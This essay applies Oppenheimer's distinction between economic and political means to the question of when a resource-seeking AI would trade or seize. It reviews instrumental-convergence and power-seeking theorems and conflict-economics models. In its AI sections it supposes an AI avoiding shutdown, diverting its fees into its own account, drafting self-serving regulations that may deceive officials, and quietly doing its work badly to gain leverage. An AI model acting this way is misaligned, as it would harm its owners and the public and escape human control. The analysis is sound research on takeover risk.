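# Economic and political means of acquiring wealth, and when a resource-seeking AI would turn to seizure

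## The two means of acquiring wealth and the question they raise about AI

In *The State*, the German sociologist Franz Oppenheimer (1908) called the two ways people acquire wealth "the economic means" and "the political means". The economic means are producing things or trading for them, and the political means are taking what others have produced without giving anything of equal worth in return. Oppenheimer introduced the terms to explain where states come from. They also bear on a much newer argument, which holds that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would seek money, energy, computing power and materials whatever its final purpose, because these help with almost any purpose. Many researchers consider that argument a reason to fear for humanity's future. But an agent that wants more resources might earn, buy or seize them, and the argument alone does not establish which it would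 do.

### Oppenheimer's distinction

Oppenheimer, a native of Berlin, practised medicine before he turned to economics, and in 1919 he became professor of sociology at Frankfurt. He was a liberal who valued free exchange, but he also sympathised with socialism and regarded capitalism as exploitation. He reconciled these views by blaming the exploitation on privileges that states had created by force. In *The State* he attacked the belief that class societies grew peacefully out of some people's thrift and others' idleness. Following the jurist Ludwig Gumplowicz, he argued that states began when one group conquered another and set up an organisation to keep living off the conquered group's labour.

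Franz Oppenheimer reasoned that people can get the food, clothing and housing they need by work or by robbery. Because "robbery" sounds criminal, he proposed more neutral names. The economic means is a person's own labour and "the equivalent exchange of one's own labor for the labor of others". The political means is "the unrequited appropriation of the labor of others". This definition covers raids, slavery and the tribute that a conquered village pays every year, and he called the state itself "an organization of the political means". Seizure, which is taking what another holds by force or theft, without consent or payment, is the plainest form of the political means.

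Oppenheimer insisted that both means serve the same end. Karl Marx, he complained, had confused purpose with method by calling slavery an "economic category": the slaveholder's purpose is economic, but his means is force. It follows that knowing what someone wants does not tell you how he will go about getting it. (The line is less clean than it looks, since Oppenheimer also held that force lay behind the existing ownership of land.)

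The American essayist Albert Jay Nock adopted the distinction in *Our Enemy, the State* (1935), where he compared the state's founders and beneficiaries to a class of professional criminals. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, brought it into modern libertarianism.

### An AI that wants resources

The newer argument rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) starts its critique from a much-quoted 2012 statement of the thesis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is one candidate. Acquiring resources is another, since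 an AI that proves theorems and an AI that runs a factory can both use more electricity.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to amass resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes how they might do it, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so the robot acquires the subgoals of getting both. Omohundro concluded that this harmless-looking goal would motivate it to break into computers and rob banks. Paying tutors is Oppenheimer's economic means and robbing banks is his political means, but Omohundro passes over the difference.

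Omohundro's general statement also mixes the two means. He wrote that where others hold resources, systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Of these, only trade is an economic means. In the same passage he expected such systems to explore space and to develop solar and fusion energy, which is production and need not involve taking anything from others.

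Omohundro did not say when a system would pick one item on that list over another, but he gave some reasons to expect the harmful ones. Nothing in the chess goal counts against murder, and whoever reaches a resource first can keep rivals from using it. But having no objection to theft is not a reason to steal, and a system in a hurry can still buy from an owner who will sell today. He proposed giving such systems cooperative goals and building laws and enforcement around them, like those that keep most human sociopaths from causing harm. This remedy makes sense only if consequences can change which means a system chooses.

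### From wanting more to taking it

Instrumental convergence can mean two claims of very different strength. The weaker is that an AI would want more resources. The stronger is that it would take them in ways that disempower people, meaning that humanity suffers a lasting loss of its ability to decide its own affairs. Thorstad distinguishes three claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they would do so to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Fears of AI takeover depend on this last claim, and Thorstad finds that arguments for it often establish only one of the milder ones.

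An agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the rest to one of them. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

Scruples can keep an agent from taking what it wants, but prices can too, even if the agent has no scruples. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own. It can trade money, effort or computing power for the zinc at the market price, or it can steal it.

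As an invented example, suppose the zinc is worth 100 to the AI and its price is 30. If the effort, damage and expected punishment from stealing it amount to 10, theft leaves the AI with 90 and purchase leaves it with 70, so it steals. If they amount to 50, theft leaves only 50, so it buys. The AI wants the zinc equally in both cases. Doubling that desire to 200 changes neither decision, because it adds 100 to the value of each option. Desire does matter if the AI cannot afford the price, since theft may then be the only way to get the metal. If theft might fail, a stronger desire favors buying, because the AI gains more from the reliable route. So the weak reading can be fully true of this AI while the strong reading is false.

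The strong reading also requires an AI to seize resources on a scale that ends human control. An AI that steals a tonne of zinc wrongs the owner but leaves humanity in charge, and a motive for petty theft does not automatically become a motive for seizure on that larger scale.

### What the formal results establish

Several researchers have tried to formalize the thesis mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe made up of separate regions. A single agent acts in each region and moves resources among them to bring about the combination of final states it values most. If the agent is indifferent to one region, can draw resources out of it without lasting loss, and could use those resources to improve its results elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts something from that region. An agent that cares about the region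 does the same if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe this as "seizing resources", but they define the phrase as taking actions that increase the agent's pool of resources, so mining an empty asteroid or making a profitable trade would count. Their model includes people only as part of a region's state, not as separate agents who can bargain or strike back. Earlier writers had argued that powerful AI systems would behave well because cooperation and exchange are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that an agent will trade only so long as trade gains it more than force or other means would. This is surely right for the kind of agent they describe, but their theorems do not show how often trade would gain it more.

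In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) called the result for indifferent agents plausible and unsurprising, since people who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up every morning. The weight that the agent gives to the human region is an input to the model. If designers set it high, the agent in the same model carries resources into that region. This seems correct as a point about the theorem, but it moves the dispute to whether designers can reliably instil such a weight. People who worry about misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers or users did not intend) tend to doubt that they can.

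Thorstad's 2026 paper concentrates on a better-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the state, and *V*\* is the total reward an agent can collect from there by acting optimally. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a gain next period counts relative to the same gain now. Turner and colleagues proved that states that keep more options open have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. A switched-off machine can only stay off, so under most shufflings the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

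That result is about options and does not show that an agent would take other people's property. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. Thorstad criticises this gap and also objects to the method of counting states. If the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave, then by the same count most reward functions favour going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or counting states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. Similarly, there are many crimes one could commit against an old lady at a crossing, but it does not follow that a person who helps her across is lucky to have turned out that way. The danger depends on which goals training is likely to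 produce, and the theorem does not model training.

Faulty training might supply the missing motive. Thorstad grants that AI systems will pick up some unintended goals, but thinks the strong reading needs much more: systems that give human disempowerment far too little weight, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. As evidence against this, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a good answer to a hypothetical question shows that a model can produce the right reasons but doesn't show whether those reasons govern what it does when given tools and a task.

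The fullest reply so far, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defends the thesis only in part. It responds to Thorstad's earlier paper and to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which finds that agents with randomly selected desires lean towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving the desires they have, but does not count power among the things such agents converge on. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the thesis and tries to isolate it. In the framework, an agent with random goals moves through a tree of choices, and a position confers more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. The agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another offers and more, and chooses it with probability 1 if it widens the range in every direction. Money, energy and computing power roughly fit that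 description, though Tarsney admits that the fit takes "quite a bit of idealization".

This is good support for the weak reading, but Tarsney also proves its limits. Most real choices remove some options and add others, and no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent content with most outcomes wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the few it likes. The thesis predicts more when an agent could gain near-absolute power. It may predict rather little in a crowded world, where even the strongest party cannot hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous.

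Tarsney leaves the strong reading open. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would agree to any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings without taking power from the others. Where agents want different things and will not give way, Tarsney expects power to be at least partly a contest, but does not work out when seeking it means disempowering others. The theorems also do not distinguish between ways of acquiring resources. Doubling an AI's computing power strengthens its position equally whether it rented the machines or broke into them, unless the way it got them changes what it can do next.

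Oppenheimer attributes seizure to circumstances. Peasants had little reason to raid other peasants, he argued, since a farmer could carry off only what he already had at home, and surplus grain soon spoiled. Hunters had no use for slaves, so they killed their captives or adopted them. Herdsmen enslaved their captives because large herds needed extra hands, and their mobile, disciplined camps were hard to resist. The ethnography is more than a century old, and a footnote in the book concedes that some farming peoples were among the most warlike known. Still, the herdsman in this account need not be greedier than the farmer, because he gains more by taking. The question for AI is under what conditions seizure becomes the better route for an agent that only seeks more resources, and neither Omohundro's list nor the theorems answer it.

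## Whether production and seizure can be separated when property rests on force

Asking when an agent would switch from trade to seizure assumes that the two are different. Writers with very different politics have doubted this. They argue that people can sell only what they own, and that owning something means being able to keep others away from it, by force if necessary. If they are right, exchange rests on force, and Oppenheimer's economic means already contains the political means he contrasted with it.

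### The force behind ownership

Oppenheimer held a version of this view himself. He attacked the thrift theory of class, which works only if all the fertile land is taken, since otherwise nobody would need to work for someone else. He calculated that dividing Germany's 34 million hectares of farmland equally among the 17 million people who lived by farming would give a family of five ten hectares, and he thought seven and a half were enough for a comfortable life. He concluded that even in Germany, land was scarce only because conquerors and their heirs had closed it off in large estates, which he called "the first creation and the last stronghold of the political means".

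Oppenheimer argued that the estates then depressed wages everywhere else. People with no land to farm moved to the towns, where they competed for too few jobs, and employers could pay them less than their work was worth. In his view, a factory owner who never used force and paid every agreed wage in full still profited from an old seizure of land. His economic means required an *equivalent* exchange, and he did not think a landless worker could get one.

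The sum is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the townspeople, many of whom, by his own account, the estates had driven off the land. He also predicted that profit would disappear along with the great estates, but employers in Japan and Taiwan kept making profits after land reform broke up the large holdings there following the Second World War. The objection, however, depends only on the much weaker claim that many land titles originated in military conquest.

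The American legal scholar Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, found force in ordinary bargaining as well. He was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property only stops people from using violence against owners. Hale replied that the law also forbids a stranger to walk off peacefully with a bag of peanuts, and a buyer pays the owner five cents to lift that ban. A worker without property is in the same position with more at stake. He must eat, but other people own the food and the land and machines he would need to produce it. He takes a job on an employer's terms because property law closes off the alternatives. Hale compared prices to a tobacco tax, since people can avoid either by going without the goods, but both are compulsory for those who don't.

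Customers and workers can also apply pressure, by keeping their cash or quitting. Hale thought that employers pay more than subsistence mostly to keep workers from leaving. A slaveholder, by contrast, feeds his slaves only because hungry slaves work badly. Hale concluded that everyone's income depends on the strength of their power to coerce, "offensive and defensive". He intended no moral judgment by the word "coerce".

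In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that, by Hale's reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the dying patient who needs it. Zwolinski grants that property involves coercion but thinks we should ask how much the coercion matters, which would let us distinguish a company town from a competitive labour market with a decent safety net. Hale could accept the kidney example, since he did not use "coercion" to blame anyone. But he uses the same word for a strike, a price tag and an armed robbery, and anyone trying to forecast an agent's conduct needs to know which of them to expect.

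California's gold fields are a rare case of property forming almost without a state. Within weeks of the first discovery in 1848, the American military governor abolished the Mexican rules on mining rights without replacing them. John Umbeck's *The California Gold Rush* (1977) studies what the miners did next. Nearly all of them carried guns, but there was little violence in 1848 because gold-bearing land was plentiful and moving upstream was easier than fighting. When tens of thousands more people arrived in 1849, the miners held meetings and divided the ground into claims. One claimant posted a notice that district law "backed up by shotgun amendments" protected his fifty feet.

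Umbeck collected nearly 200 of the miners' contracts, and a majority vote had set the terms of every one. At one river bar, the newcomers outnumbered the claim holders and voted to cut every claim to forty feet, and the holders had to submit. Umbeck reasoned that if miners shoot about equally well, the larger group would win any fight, so a vote produces the same result without one.

Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, dispute how much security this produced. They found that the mining codes gave as much attention to the rights of claim-jumpers as to those of claim holders, which led to constant insecurity and litigation. In *Gold Rush Legacy*, they add that jumping became the most common way to acquire a claim, because the rules often favoured a jumper who would work the ground sooner. If they are right, the orderly system Umbeck described permitted a good deal of seizure. But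 force and votes only settled who could dig where, and miners still had to dig to get any gold.

The political economists Shimshon Bichler and Jonathan Nitzan go further than any of these writers. In a passage quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Property as Power*, they call private ownership "wholly and only an institution of exclusion". They note that anyone could technically drive off in your car, and that ownership exists to stop them. In *The Capital as Power Approach* (2023), they reject the division between economics and politics, which they trace to the struggle of medieval merchants against feudal lords. Capital, in their theory, is the present value of the earnings that investors expect, adjusted for risk. Investors will pay for anything that raises those earnings, whether a better steel mill or a friendly government.

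This is a fair point about share prices, which do not show how a company makes its money, but "wholly and only" goes too far. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, distinguishes an owner's power to use a thing from the owner's power over the people who must leave it alone, and ownership gives both. Katz (2020), in *Power and Capital*, also observes that Bichler and Nitzan implicitly treat some uses of capitalist power as less destructive than others. Owners sometimes invest, expand production and hire workers, and at other times concentrate on mergers and price manipulation that benefit nobody else. This contrast is close to Oppenheimer's distinction.

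### Three tests for seizure

These arguments show that force backs what people hold, but not that every way of acquiring more uses force in the same way. Defenders of the distinction between production and seizure have tried to draw it with one of three tests: moral title, existing rules, or effects.

Rothbard and the philosopher Robert Nozick use moral title to separate production from seizure. For Rothbard, people own their bodies, the unowned land they first put to use, and whatever others give or sell them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick held that a holding is just if it goes back through voluntary transfers to a just first acquisition. A guard may use force as a burglar does, but to defend a title rather than violate one. *Property Power and Freedom* describes the natural-rights tradition as holding that others must respect such titles whether or not a state makes them.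 Rothbard was strict about what counts as an invasion. In an essay on the Mises Institute website, he criticises the economist Friedrich Hayek for stretching "coercion" to cover a nagging spouse, whom the other spouse is free to leave.

Hale had already noticed that this kind of definition is circular. If pressure is coercive only when it violates somebody's rights, we have to settle who has which rights before we can call anything coercive. We cannot then defend a distribution of property by pointing out that people trade freely under it. In practice, hardly anyone can trace land back to a just first acquisition. Nozick said that past injustices call for rectification but left the details largely open.

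We could instead judge by the rules in force, which are easier to look up. A taking is then seizure if law or settled custom forbids it. The economist Daniel Klein comes close to this position in *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (Cato Unbound, 2007). Klein admits grey areas, such as the "range country" rules in Montana that let neighbours' cattle wander onto your land, but he thinks ordinary ideas of ownership and consent apply so widely that we can treat such cases as exceptions. The test's weakness is that nothing the lawmaker approves counts as seizure, so a slaveholder in a slave state would seize nothing. Hale pointed out that if "coercion" means only what the law forbids, then every legal system forbids all private coercion by definition.

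The effects test depends on whether the dealing leaves the holder at least as well off as they would have been without it, and whether total output rises or falls. Some people defend markets on similar grounds. Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007) describes an "instrumental" case for markets that depends entirely on how well they serve social aims, not on any rights that predate institutions.

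The effects test needs a baseline. A hungry worker is better off with a job than without one, but might be better off still if nobody had fenced off the land. Comparing the deal with no deal takes the fence for granted. That makes sense when forecasting what someone will do next, but it is a poor way to judge whether the land should have been fenced off. The test must also ignore losses from competition, because a new bakery may draw customers away from the old baker but takes nothing that he holds. Nor does the test strictly require consent, since someone who takes your car and leaves twice its value on the doorstep may have made you better off. Such cases are rare, partly because the taker has to guess what the holder would have accepted.

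### Five cases

The tests give different answers once the example is more complicated than a theft.

| Case | Moral title | Rules in force | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A builder buys timber | Exchange, if the seller's title is good | Lawful | Both sides expect to gain; output usually rises |
| A state taxes incomes | Seizure, for Rothbard | Lawful | Depends on what the money pays for |
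| A salt company lobbies for a monopoly | Violates its rivals' right to trade | Lawful | Customers and rivals lose; output falls |
| A landlord encloses a common | Depends on whether long use gives a title | Lawful if parliament approves | Commoners may lose even if output rises |
| An army conquers a valley, and its settlers then trade | Seizure, and later buyers receive stolen goods | Unlawful under the old rules, lawful under the conqueror's | The old holders lose; the later traders gain |

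The timber is easy to classify unless the forest itself was stolen. The tests disagree much more about taxes. Nozick thought taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour. But most taxpayers may come out ahead if a tax pays for courts and roads that nobody would have built alone. They will not if it pays for a palace, although the rules in force treat both taxes alike.

With the monopoly, legality hides the taking. The government bans the salt company's competitors, and the company raises its price. Every customer still buys willingly, given the ban, so the loss shows up only when we compare the market with and without it. In a 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft, the economist Gordon Tullock explained why the damage goes beyond the higher price. A burglar who moves a television from one house to another has not destroyed it. But burglars spend time and tools on burglary, and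 households spend money on locks, and none of that effort produces a television. In the same way, if a monopoly is worth 100 to whoever gets it, companies will spend up to 100 on lobbying for it, and their opponents will spend more to stop them. Economists call this rent-seeking. (A "rent" here is income beyond what is needed to keep a resource in its present use.)

William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, applied the idea to ambitious people generally. He defined entrepreneurs as people ingenious at increasing their own wealth, power and prestige, and he saw no reason to assume that their methods would benefit anyone else. One unproductive method is to find a new legal manoeuvre that diverts rents to its first user. Baumol's main hypothesis was that the supply of such people and their aims change less than the "rules of the game", which determine whether invention or extraction brings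 greater rewards.

One of his examples is ancient Rome, where men of rank could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending and public office, but not from industry or commerce. Cicero, who had a reputation for honesty, governed the province of Cilicia in 51 and 50 BC and came away with 2.2 million sesterces. He had once said that 600,000 a year would support a life of luxury. The historian Moses Finley, whom Baumol quotes, insisted that these were legitimate profits of office, not corruption. By Oppenheimer's definition, they were still gained by political means to the extent that Cicero gave the province nothing of equal value in return.

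Baumol relied on historians' work and did not regard his cases as conclusive. Kalantaridis (2014), in *Institutional change in the Schumpeterian-Baumolian construct*, writes that a growing body of empirical research supports Baumol's hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, extraction can increase in a society without its people becoming greedier.

Enclosure is harder, because the two parts of the effects test can conflict. A model of open-access land that Umbeck used shows how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when *n* people dig a gold field, each finds 30 − *n* ounces a month, and that anyone can earn the equivalent of 10 ounces elsewhere. If access is free, people keep arriving until there are 20 diggers, who find 10 ounces each and 200 in total. If an owner then fences the field and admits only ten, they find 20 ounces each, so the field still yields 200, and the ten people turned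 away earn another 100 elsewhere. Total output rises from 200 to 300. The owner pays the ten diggers the going wage of 10 each and keeps the remaining 100.

Everyone earned 10 before the fence went up, so nobody loses in this example if the displaced people find equally good work. If they instead crowd into other jobs and drive wages down, they lose and the landlord gains, though total output may still be higher than before. The landlord could compensate them out of the extra output, but nothing in the model makes him do so. Oppenheimer describes a harsher version, in which kings gave nobles most of the peasants' common land and the nobles in return let the crown tax and conscript the peasants.

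Whether the settlers' trade in the conquered valley looks like production or seizure depends on how far back the observer looks. Each sale after the conquest benefits both buyer and seller, but a record that includes the invasion shows that the settlers are dealing in stolen land. We can therefore infer little from a long history of orderly trade about how a trader got its goods, or about what it would do if it could easily conquer the next valley.

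### Blame and prediction

Moral title is probably the right test for assigning blame, even if it is hard to establish, but it is much less useful for predicting seizure. If two warehouses hold identical computer chips behind identical guards, and one owner bought the chips honestly while the other swindled somebody out of them, an acquirer with no scruples faces the same obstacles and risks at both, unless the victim of the swindle is still looking for the chips.

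Legality matters more, because police and courts can deter taking, but the risk of punishment is only one consideration among others. American soldiers in California earned $7 a month, and the penalties for desertion ran from years of hard labour to death. When gold was found nearby, the garrison shrank from about 1,059 men in April 1847 to about 660 during 1848, according to Umbeck. Some had been discharged at the end of the war, but many deserted. The law had not changed, but the reward for breaking it had grown, and the departures left fewer people to enforce it.

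The effect on the current holder is a better guide to behaviour, because holders react to it. Someone who gains from a deal will cooperate and return to trade again, while someone who loses will hide the goods or fight, and may produce less next year. Even an agent that cares nothing for rights or laws has to deal with that resistance. For forecasting, the distinction therefore applies to individual moves. An agent uses the economic means when it produces something itself, or when it gets something on terms that the present holder considers at least as good as no deal. It uses the political means when it gains at the holder's expense and has to overcome or get around the holder's objection.

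This concedes a lot to Hale and Umbeck. Force does decide who holds what at the start, and it affects prices. Thompson's superintelligence bought its zinc only when stealing it would have cost more. The force behind property is therefore one of the reasons an unscrupulous agent buys, and a forecaster needs to know how strong that force is. But it doesn't follow that buying and stealing are the same act.

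### An AI that is property, and an AI that writes rules

Legality is an especially poor guide for an AI that is itself property, because it has no legal title to anything it earns. Suppose it translates contracts for a fee and moves part of the money into an account it controls. The customers paid willingly and got good translations. Under the rules in force, the whole fee belongs to the system's owner, so keeping any of it is theft, just as emptying a stranger's bank account would be. Moral title depends on the unsettled question of whether an AI can have rights. If it can, the owner may be the one taking wages from the system. The effects test separates the two acts, because the system produced something customers wanted before keeping part of the owner's proceeds, while emptying the account would produce nothing and take money the stranger already had.

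If an owner would shut an AI down for earning its own money as well as for stealing, the threat of punishment gives the AI no reason to prefer earning. Some proposals to give AIs property rights are meant to fix this by letting them earn lawfully. Hale's comparison of slaves and wage workers applies here too. An owner supplies a machine with electricity for the owner's own benefit, and a machine with no right to refuse work has no lawful way to bargain for more. But Hale also noted that the law neither creates nor destroys workers' actual power to withhold their services. An AI that could do its job badly without anyone noticing would have some of that power, whatever its legal status.

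An AI that helps write the rules raises the opposite problem, because it can take things without breaking the rules. Suppose a ministry asks a system to draft regulations for allocating scarce electricity grid connections. The draft gives priority to data centres with a technical feature that only the company running the system has. Once the regulations pass, the company gets its connection, and a factory that had been next in line waits another three years. This is Baumol's legal manoeuvre with a machine as the entrepreneur. It also resembles Oppenheimer's account of ruling classes that frame legislation in their own interest. If the officials understood the draft and wanted it, the case is close to ordinary lobbying. If the system deceived them, or was merely very persuasive, it is a borderline case of consent.

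The factory loses its place in either case, and its owners had no chance to refuse. Larger rule changes could transfer land, tax revenue or control of public services in the same way, so an AI could in principle disempower people through a series of lawful acts. An auditor who looked only for broken laws would miss this kind of taking. To detect it, the auditor would have to compare what people held before and after the rule changed, and ask whether those who lost could have refused.

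## Economic models of producing, defending and taking

Economists usually assume that selfish people bargain. In *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, Stergios Skaperdas finds this odd, because someone selfish enough to "haggle to death over price" should sometimes use force instead. He imagines Robinson, who catches fish, and Xena, a warrior princess who gathers coconuts. Standard theory can predict the price they will trade at, but it doesn't explain why Xena wouldn't hit Robinson with the coconuts and take all his fish.

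Since the 1960s, a growing number of economists have treated seizure as another use for an agent's time and resources. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* describes two methods of making a living, "production and exchange" and "predation and conflict". This distinction is close to Oppenheimer's, although Hirshleifer puts lawsuits and strikes in the second group along with wars. Such models let us calculate when an agent without scruples gains more by taking than by trading.

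### Deterring a thief

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time. On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, but may want the same basic things.

A simple version compares theft with trade. Let *G* be the value of the loot, *q* the chance of capture, *P* the penalty and *E* the gain from trading instead. If a captured thief loses the loot and also pays the penalty, theft pays when

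(1 − *q*)*G* − *qP* > *E*.

Suppose the loot is worth 100, the penalty is 200 and trade would bring in 40. The expected return from theft is then 100 − 300*q*, which exceeds 40 only if *q*, the chance of capture, is below 20%. If trade would bring in 70, the chance has to be below 10%. A higher income from trade therefore deters theft even if policing stays the same.

In Becker's own equation, the captured offender pays the penalty but keeps the loot, which raises the threshold in the first example from 20% to 30%. Which version fits depends on whether the loot can be recovered. Police can return stolen computer chips to their owner, but not computing time the thief has already used.

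The choice of version also affects whether raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity. Becker reported that people with judicial experience thought it did. In his equation, an offender who cares only about the average result responds equally to a 10% rise in the chance or the penalty, so Becker inferred that offenders must like risk. That inference isn't needed if a caught thief also loses the loot. In the example, theft is worth 40 at a 20% chance of capture. Raising the chance by a tenth, to 22%, lowers that value to 34, while raising the penalty by a tenth lowers it only to 36.

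Becker's model allows for conscience, since one of its variables is a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. If stealing feels as bad to someone as losing 60, theft is no better for that person than trade, even with no chance of being caught. The equation can explain Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, even if he were guaranteed to escape, in the same way.

If an owner would shut an AI down for earning its own money as readily as for stealing, earning is worth only (1 − *q*)*E* − *qP*. Theft is then worth more than earning whenever the loot is worth more than *E*, unless capture is certain.

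Becker's thief is too weak to change *q* or *P*. The police determine *q*, the courts determine *P*, and the theft damages neither institution. The model doesn't describe someone strong enough to defeat the police, or a thief whose victim can fight back. In a later lecture, Becker, like Tullock, traced the social cost of theft to the effort that thieves and their victims spend against each other. In his original essay, he reported that property crimes cost Americans about $4 billion in 1965 and private protection about $2 billion.

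### Two producers who can also arm

Other models let both sides choose how much to spend on force. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo published one in 1954, but hardly anyone followed it up until Hirshleifer and others did in the late 1980s. Garfinkel and Skaperdas survey the results in *Economics of Conflict* (2006).

In the basic model, two agents have 100 units of resources each, which they split between production and arms. Each unit that goes into production makes one unit of goods. The goods form a common pool, and there is no court or police force to settle who owns them. If the agents hold arms *F*₁ and *F*₂, the first agent's share of the pool is

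*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures the decisiveness of force, or how much a lead in arms improves the outcome. The share can also be read as the chance of winning the whole pool in a fight. The two readings are equivalent for a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average result.

If neither agent armed, each could produce 100 and keep 100. But either could then spend a single unit on arms and take the entire remaining pool of 199. So both arm, and they stop where one more unit of arms costs as much as it brings in. When both hold *F*, an extra unit raises an agent's share by about *m*/4*F*, and the pool contains 200 − 2*F*. The cost is one unit of goods that the agent would otherwise have produced, of which it would have received half. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

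(*m*/4*F*) × (200 − 2*F*) = ½, and therefore *F* = 100*m*/(1 + *m*).

At *m* = 1, each agent spends 50 on arms. Together they produce 100 instead of 200, and each receives 50. Neither can do better by changing only its own spending. For example, an agent that raised its arms to 51 would get 50.5% of 99, slightly less than 50.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share for a side with twice its rival's arms | Arms per agent | Goods produced by both | Goods each receives |
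| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 133 | 67 |
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 67 | 67 | 33 |

The agents want the same thing in every row, and only the usefulness of force changes. We can think of *m* as the absence of luck. When it is low, the weaker side often wins by chance, so extra arms achieve little. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from real conflicts. We can therefore use the model to predict whether a change in *m* will raise or lower the waste on arms, but not how much any actual pair of rivals will waste.

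The result that somebody always arms depends on the formula for dividing the pool. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* contrasts the ratio formula with one based on the difference between the two sides' arms, in which an agent's share follows an S-shaped curve as its lead grows. Under the difference formula, an unarmed agent still keeps part of the pool. Suppose the curve is so flat that a lead of 10 units yields only 52.5% of the pool. An agent that spends 10 on arms against an unarmed neighbour then gets 52.5% of the remaining 190, just under the 100 it would have had in peace, so both can stay unarmed.

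Agents can also arm without fighting. If a fight at *m* = 1 would destroy a fifth of the goods, each agent can expect 40 from fighting, so both do better by dividing the pool peacefully and taking 50 each. They still spend 50 each on arms, because the arms determine how they divide the pool. An observer would see no theft between them, even though half of their wealth has gone into weapons.

This peace is less attractive if a victory would last. Suppose a war destroys this year's goods, but the winner then controls all 200 units permanently and no longer needs arms. An even chance of winning is worth 100 units a year from next year onwards, while armed peace is worth 50 a year starting now. An agent patient enough to have a discount factor above one half does better by going to war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that patience can therefore cause wars, although many economists expect it to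 encourage cooperation. Both agents would prefer to disarm and share, but neither can trust the other to stay disarmed.

Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that rivals can coexist without a common authority only if *m*, the decisiveness of force, is low enough and their incomes are high enough for them to survive. This may be the most important implication of *m* for arguments about AI takeover. An AI that seizes things might do damage for years without taking over if force is only mildly decisive, but highly decisive force could turn an early lead into the lasting control that the strong reading of instrumental convergence requires.

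### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer found that the richer side in these contests often ends up with a smaller share than it started with, which he called the paradox of power. Suppose one agent has 140 units and the other has 60, with *m* = 1. Each still spends 50 on arms, because the amount depends on their average wealth. That is 36% of the richer agent's resources and 83% of the poorer agent's. They produce 100 between them and get 50 each, so the poorer agent starts with 30% of the resources and ends with half of the goods.

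The richer agent could arm more heavily than its rival, but it would be worse off. With 90 units of arms it would win 64% of the pool, but the pool would shrink to 60 and its share would be only 39. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith explain that poorer contenders have a rational motive to fight harder. But the richer agent's restraint depends on its caring about goods, and an agent that wanted control for its own sake would build more than 50 units of arms.

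The two sides no longer end up equal if one is too poor to match the other's arms. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, this happens when the poorer side has less than *m*/(*m* + 2) of the richer side's resources, which is a third when *m* = 1. In that case, an agent with 20 units facing one with 180 puts all 20 into arms. The richer agent puts in 43 and gets about 68% of the pool. The poorer agent still ends up with 43 units of goods, more than twice what it could have produced by itself.

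Durham and colleagues add that the richer side can increase its share if force is decisive enough. With the same 180 and 20 units but *m* = 4, the richer agent starts with 90% of the resources and takes about 93% of the pool. Wealth is also a bigger advantage when agents dislike risk or when each side's inputs make the other's more productive.

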